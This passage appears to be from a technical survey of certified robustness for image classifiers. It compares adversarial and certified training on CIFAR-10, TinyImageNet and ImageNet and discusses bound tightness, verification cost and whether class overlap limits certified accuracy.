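| Adversarial | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 21.8% | 58.4% | 100% |
| Adversarial | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 52.8% | 65.8% | 82.6% |
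| Adversarial | Downscaled ImageNet, 1/255 | 59.7% | 74.7% | 100% |
| Certified | MNIST, 0.1 | 4.1% | 13.4% | 14.5% |
| Certified | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 18.5% | 29.3% | 35.4% |
| Certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 44.9% | 63.2% | 64.5% |
| Certified | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 56.2% | 67.7% | 72.1% |
| Certified | Downscaled ImageNet, 1/255 | 71.8% | 82.1% | 86.0% |

On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, the adversarially trained network has a slightly lower attack error than the certified one, but almost none of its predictions are certified, so its robust error could be anywhere between about 27% and 99%.

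De Palma computed the certified errors of the adversarially trained networks on only the first 500 test images, because verifying such networks takes a long time. These images aren't always a fair sample. On downscaled ImageNet, the certified network has a certified error of 94.4% on the first 500 images and 86.0% on all 50,000. This difference is far too large to be chance, and may arise because the images are sorted by class. On TinyImageNet, the first 500 images are easier than average, and the certified errors on them are 67.4% with certified training and 82.6% with adversarial training.

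Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, found a similar contrast with a different verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN. The verifier certified none of the first ten images on any of five adversarially trained networks within 1,000 seconds per image. Their certified MNIST network for ε = 0.1 had an attack error of 1.45% and a certified error of 1.47%, which leaves two images in 10,000 undecided.

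At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, a network produced by certified training had a certified error of 6.02%, while an adversarially trained network had an attack error of 6.17%. Certified error is an upper bound on robust error and attack error is a lower bound, so the certified network provably has the lower robust error on this test set.

### Unstable neurons and depth

For an unstable neuron with pre-activation bounds l and u, the triangle relaxation allows outputs that are too high by up to u|l|/(u + |l|). With bounds of −1 and 1, an input of 0 should give an output of 0, but the triangle allows 0.5. The next layer multiplies this error by its weights and adds up the errors from many neurons. The combined error widens that layer's pre-activation bounds, which makes more neurons unstable and enlarges their triangles.

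Interval bounds can widen quickly from layer to layer. A neuron's interval radius is at most the sum of its absolute weights times the largest radius in the previous layer. If that sum is 3 in every layer, a perturbation of 2/255, or 0.0078, can grow to a radius of 5.7 after six layers. Halving the weights in every layer lowers this limit by a factor of 64, to 0.09. Errors in linear bounds also carry into later layers.

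Branch and bound can remove this error by splitting neurons into on and off cases, but it can finish only if the bounds are tight enough to settle most cases after a few splits.

Adversarial training does little to prevent any of this. It lowers the loss at the points the attack finds, and large weights can achieve that if their effects cancel at those points. IBP-R adds a penalty to adversarial training that is zero for stable neurons and grows with u·|l| for each unstable neuron, where u·|l| is twice the area of the neuron's triangle. In De Palma's experiments on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, networks trained with this penalty had a mean certified error of 39.2%, compared with 98.8% for the adversarially trained network in the table. Their attack error was 32.5% instead of 26.7%, and their ordinary test error was 20.5% instead of 11.8%. The penalty both narrows the pre-activation bounds and reduces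 the number of unstable neurons, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

### What an undecided image can mean

An undecided image may be robust, or it may have an adversarial example that the attack missed. On the certified MNIST network in the table, the exact solver settled every image and found adversarial examples that PGD had missed for about one in a hundred. These misses account for the whole gap between certified error and attack error.

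On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, much of the gap between certified error and attack error under fast bounds comes from the verifier. In figures collected by Kaulen and colleagues, a network trained with MTL-IBP, a method that mixes attacks and intervals, had a certified error of 48.7% with an incomplete verifier and 36.8% with branch and bound. About 12% of the test images were therefore robust, but the incomplete verifier could not prove it. A new network they trained with the same settings had an attack error of 31.2%. If the two networks are about equally robust, roughly 6% of the images remain undecided after branch and bound.

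Nobody knows how many of these remaining images are robust. Running the search longer seems to settle few of them. Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image and found that their comparisons of training methods hardly changed.

For an adversarially trained network, the verifier leaves nearly every image that survives the attack undecided. Most of these are probably robust, because the error AutoAttack finds is very close to the true error on networks where the verifier can settle almost every image. But those networks were trained to be easy to analyse, and an attack may miss more errors on other networks.

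### Why minimising a loose bound makes it tight

A small change to the two-neuron network from the earlier sections shows how training can tighten a bound. Let c be a weight between 0 and 1:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + c·x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − c·x2)

margin = 2.5 − h1 − h2

With c = 1, this is the original network. In the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1, the true worst margin is 0.5 for every c, because the contributions of x2 cancel when both neurons are on. The interval bound is 0.5 − 2c, and CROWN's linear bound is 0.5 − c.

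| c | Interval bound | Linear bound | True worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Training that raises the interval bound reduces c. The bound certifies the input once c is below 0.25, and it is exact at c = 0. The input was robust all along, and training only removed the weights that made this hard to prove. However, at c = 0 the network no longer uses x2, so ordinary test error rises if x2 helps tell the classes apart.

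For a real network, the program computes a lower bound on every margin, then calculates the usual loss with these bounds in place of the actual margins. The result is an upper bound on the loss anywhere in the ball. Gradient descent lowers this number both by making the network more robust and by making the bound tighter.

Networks trained with interval bounds have usually had better results than those trained with tighter bounds, even though tighter bounds should restrict the network less. In the example, the linear bound pushes c down only half as hard as the interval bound. Melis and colleagues cite research which found that tighter relaxations make the loss less continuous and harder to minimise. They also cite a finding that interval training makes the bounds tighter as they pass through the network, while training with other relaxations does not.

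### From pure bounds to mixtures with attacks

Wong and Kolter trained networks on their dual bound in 2017 and reached a certified error of 5.8% on MNIST at ε = 0.1, compared with 100% for their ordinary network. Gowal and colleagues then trained on intervals alone. To keep training stable, they started with ordinary training, then gradually increased ε and shifted weight from the ordinary loss to the bound over hundreds of passes through the data. Training with CROWN-IBP, the hybrid of interval and linear bounds, followed in 2019. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened training with better starting weights and an extra penalty.

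These methods can produce tight bounds, but at a high cost in ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a well-tuned interval-trained network from a 2025 benchmark had a test error of 32.5%, while adversarial training gave 11.8%. Newer methods therefore bring attacks into the loss. SABR finds an adversarial example and computes intervals only over a small box near it, inside the full ball. MTL-IBP adds two losses:

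loss = α · (interval bound on the worst loss) + (1 − α) · (loss on the attacked image)

Setting α to 0 gives adversarial training and setting it to 1 gives interval training. De Palma used α = 0.004 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255. At the smaller radius, a very small weight on the interval bound is enough to make the network certifiable, because branch and bound can handle the remaining looseness.

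When α is below 1, the mixed loss is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst loss, and neither is SABR's loss. The certified error is still a valid upper bound, because the verifier checks the trained network without using anything computed during training.

Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. De Palma's CC-Dist penalises the certified network if its last hidden layer differs too much from the teacher's. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, replaces the loss on the attacked image with a measure of the difference between the network's class probabilities on that image and the teacher's on the unaltered image. Imitating the teacher helps even though the teacher itself is nearly impossible to certify. Over six training runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-Dist averaged 35.6% certified error and 18.4% test error, compared with 36.5%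 and 20.2% without the teacher. At 8/255, the teacher lowered test error by about one point and barely changed certified error.

### The best certified errors in 2026

The next table repeats the CC-Dist figures from the first table and adds the leading results by other methods. "Retuned" means that Kaulen and colleagues searched for better settings for an older method. Both they and Melis and colleagues verified their networks with alpha-beta-CROWN. SortNet is a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its developers reported its figures.

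| Test set and ε | Method | Test error | Attack error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 20.8% | 31.6% | 34.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR, retuned | 18.0% | not reported | 35.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 45.2% | not reported | 59.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 46.3% | 63.3% | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Intervals alone, retuned | 49.0% | not reported | 64.7% |
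| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 60.3% | not reported | 69.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 59.9% | 68.9% | 71.8% |

On downscaled ImageNet, CC-Dist's 86.0% is the lowest certified error in De Palma's comparison. Interval training reached 93.9% in 2018.

Small differences between methods are not very reliable. De Palma reports a certified error of 35.4% for CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but Melis and colleagues got 40.2% when they ran CC-Dist in their own software, with their own teacher and the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT. This 4.8-point difference is about ten times AD-CERT's half-point lead over De Palma's figure, though Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might reduce it.

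Comparing attack error and certified error on the same network also understates how much certification raises error, because certified training can leave both high. For networks with the same seven-layer architecture but no certified training, the lowest attack errors that De Palma and Melis and colleagues report are 26.4% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 57.5% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 65.8% on TinyImageNet and 74.7% on downscaled ImageNet. The best certified errors are higher by about 9, 2, 4 and 11 points, respectively. The gap at 8/255 is small only because of SortNet, and for ReLU networks it is about 7 points.

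Larger networks widen the difference much further. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by accuracy under AutoAttack. By 2024, its best CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255 had attack errors below 30%, about half of SortNet's certified error. Those networks are far larger and trained on millions of artificial images, so the comparison isn't like for like. It does show that the gap of about one point on AD-CERT's network isn't evidence that certified training has nearly caught up with adversarial training. The small gap means the verifier can determine that network's robust error almost exactly, but the error itself is high.

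### Problems with how researchers compare training methods

Every method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, but most papers report only one network per method. A method can look better just because its developers chose a different trade-off. Kaulen and colleagues instead compare Pareto fronts. A network is on the front if no other network from the same search is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one.

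An automatic search ran 300 training trials for each method on each benchmark, choosing each new group of settings from the results so far. Fast verifiers (intervals, CROWN-IBP and CROWN) estimated the certified error during the search. The full verifier, branch and bound, was run only on networks on the resulting Pareto front, or on a selection of them if several were nearly identical. The fast estimates ranked these networks in roughly the same order as the full verifier, with an average rank correlation of 0.76.

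The search greatly improved the results of methods that later papers had treated as obsolete. For CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, test error fell from 32.4% in an earlier benchmark to 23.7%, and certified error fell from 42.9% to 39.1%. On TinyImageNet, retuning MTL-IBP lowered test error from 64.0% to 60.3% and certified error from 72.3% to 69.3%, a bigger gain than most papers on new methods have reported.

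At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, all four of the compared methods contributed to the combined Pareto front of ordinary and certified error. Interval training and CROWN-IBP were best for users who want lower ordinary error. Retuned interval training has a certified error within half a percentage point of AD-CERT's, so the certified error of ReLU networks has improved very little at this radius since 2018.

A second problem is that researchers usually choose their settings on the test set. De Palma did so, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments to allow comparison with earlier work. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 search at both radii, using a fifth of the training images to choose the settings instead. At 2/255, every resulting front was strictly worse than the one chosen on the test set, and at 8/255 almost every one was. They conclude that published results substantially overestimate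 how well these methods work on new images. Setting images aside can also leave fewer for training, which may explain some of the difference.

### The time needed for a whole test set

Computing interval bounds for an image takes about as long as running the network twice. CROWN took about 17 seconds per image for each rival class on one processor core in 2018, and α-CROWN took 2 to 11 seconds per image in newer experiments by Chiu and colleagues.

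Branch and bound can use its whole time limit on a single image, but its average can be much lower because intervals, CROWN and PGD settle many images first. The table shows De Palma's times for CC-Dist on one graphics card and six processor cores. The training times include training the teacher. The verification times are estimates from the first 500 images, and the time per image is the estimate divided by the number of images.

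| Test set and ε | Images | Training | Verification | Verification per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10,000 | 5 hours | 30 hours | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 10,000 | 5 hours | 3 hours | 1.1 s |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 10,000 | 25 hours | 77 hours | 28 s |
| Downscaled ImageNet, 1/255 | 50,000 | 5 days | 14 days | 24 s |

De Palma also gives rough times for the actual runs, which used several kinds of graphics card and took from under 8 hours for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to about 12 days for downscaled ImageNet. Verification takes less time at 8/255 than at 2/255, although the ball is larger, because training for the larger radius put far more weight on the interval bound, so fast bounds can settle more of that network's images.

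If the estimated average of 11 seconds is right, at most 1.8% of the images can have used the full ten minutes. But 6.1% of the test images withstood AutoAttack and received no certificate, so on many of these the verifier must have either stopped early without a result or found an adversarial example that AutoAttack had missed.

An adversarially trained network would take far longer to verify. At 2/255, the attack fails on about 7,300 test images, which would then need verification. If verification ran for the full ten minutes on nearly all of them, the test set would take about 51 days, and almost all of that time would be spent on images that are never certified.

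Comparing training methods requires verifying several networks, which multiplies these times. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify the MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 1,585 hours to verify the SABR networks. A limit of 100 seconds reduced these totals to 208 and 227 hours, respectively. They argue that researchers should train networks that fast verifiers can certify, rather than raise the time limit to certify a few more images.

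### Whether overlapping classes limit certified accuracy

The images themselves might also cause high certified errors. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that no classifier can be both accurate and robust if images of different classes lie too close together. The Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier can have on a given source of images. It is above zero if some images could belong to more than one class, such as a blurred photo of an animal that might be a cat or a dog.

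Robustness raises this minimum because each image needs the same answer throughout its ball. Suppose the inputs are numbers, with class A spread evenly from 0 to 1 and class B from 1 to 2. A boundary at 1 classifies every input correctly. But an attacker who can move an input by 0.1 can push any input between 0.9 and 1.1 across the boundary, and 10% of inputs are in that range. Moving the boundary a little only changes which 10% are at risk. If the classes were more than 0.2 apart, a boundary midway between them would make every input robust.

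Zhang and Sun describe the general effect as blurring each class's distribution with the shape of the ball, and they prove that blurring never lowers the Bayes error. The proof shows that an average over the ball using a single class for all the points can't do better than one using the most likely class at each point. They then compute an upper bound on certified accuracy by counting as errors all inputs near a class boundary and those that even the best classifier would get wrong.

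On a simple two-dimensional dataset with a known distribution, a certified network reached 84.2% robust accuracy, close to the ceiling of 85.7%. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the estimated ceiling is 67.5%, which corresponds to a robust error of at least 32.5%. AD-CERT's certified error is 34.9%, so if the estimate is right, better certified training can lower it by at most 2.4 points.

The attack results make this unlikely. De Palma's adversarially trained network has an attack error of 26.7% at the same radius, which is below the supposed minimum. For that minimum to hold on this test set, AutoAttack would have to miss adversarial examples on almost 6% of the images, which is possible but would be a large failure for such a strong attack.

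The estimate also depends on an unknown distribution. Zhang and Sun approximate it by placing a smooth bump around each image and adding up the bumps for each class. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, and 50,000 training images are very few for estimating a distribution in that many dimensions, so the width of the bumps can determine much of the apparent overlap between classes. Zhang and Sun estimate the ordinary Bayes error for CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST at between 3.1% and 5.2%, yet networks with test errors below 1% on CIFAR-10 have existed for several years.

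Zhang and Sun argue that some overlap between classes is unavoidable because photographs lose information, though they mention studies that found the classes in real datasets well separated. They also point out that human annotators disagreed about more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they relabelled. This supports a minimum error above zero for new images, but it doesn't establish a figure near 32.5%. On a fixed test set with fixed labels, some classifier has a robust error of zero if no two images of different classes are within 2ε of each other. The difficulty is finding one that also works on new images and that a verifier can analyse.

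Stronger evidence suggests that current networks, training methods and bounds cause much of the certified error. At 8/255, SortNet's different architecture lowers certified error by 4.6 points compared with the best ReLU network on the same images. On TinyImageNet, better settings alone lowered certified error by 3 points. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, certified error is 72 points above attack error. Overlap between classes can't explain that difference, because a good enough attack could find an adversarial example for any image that overlap makes impossible to classify robustly.
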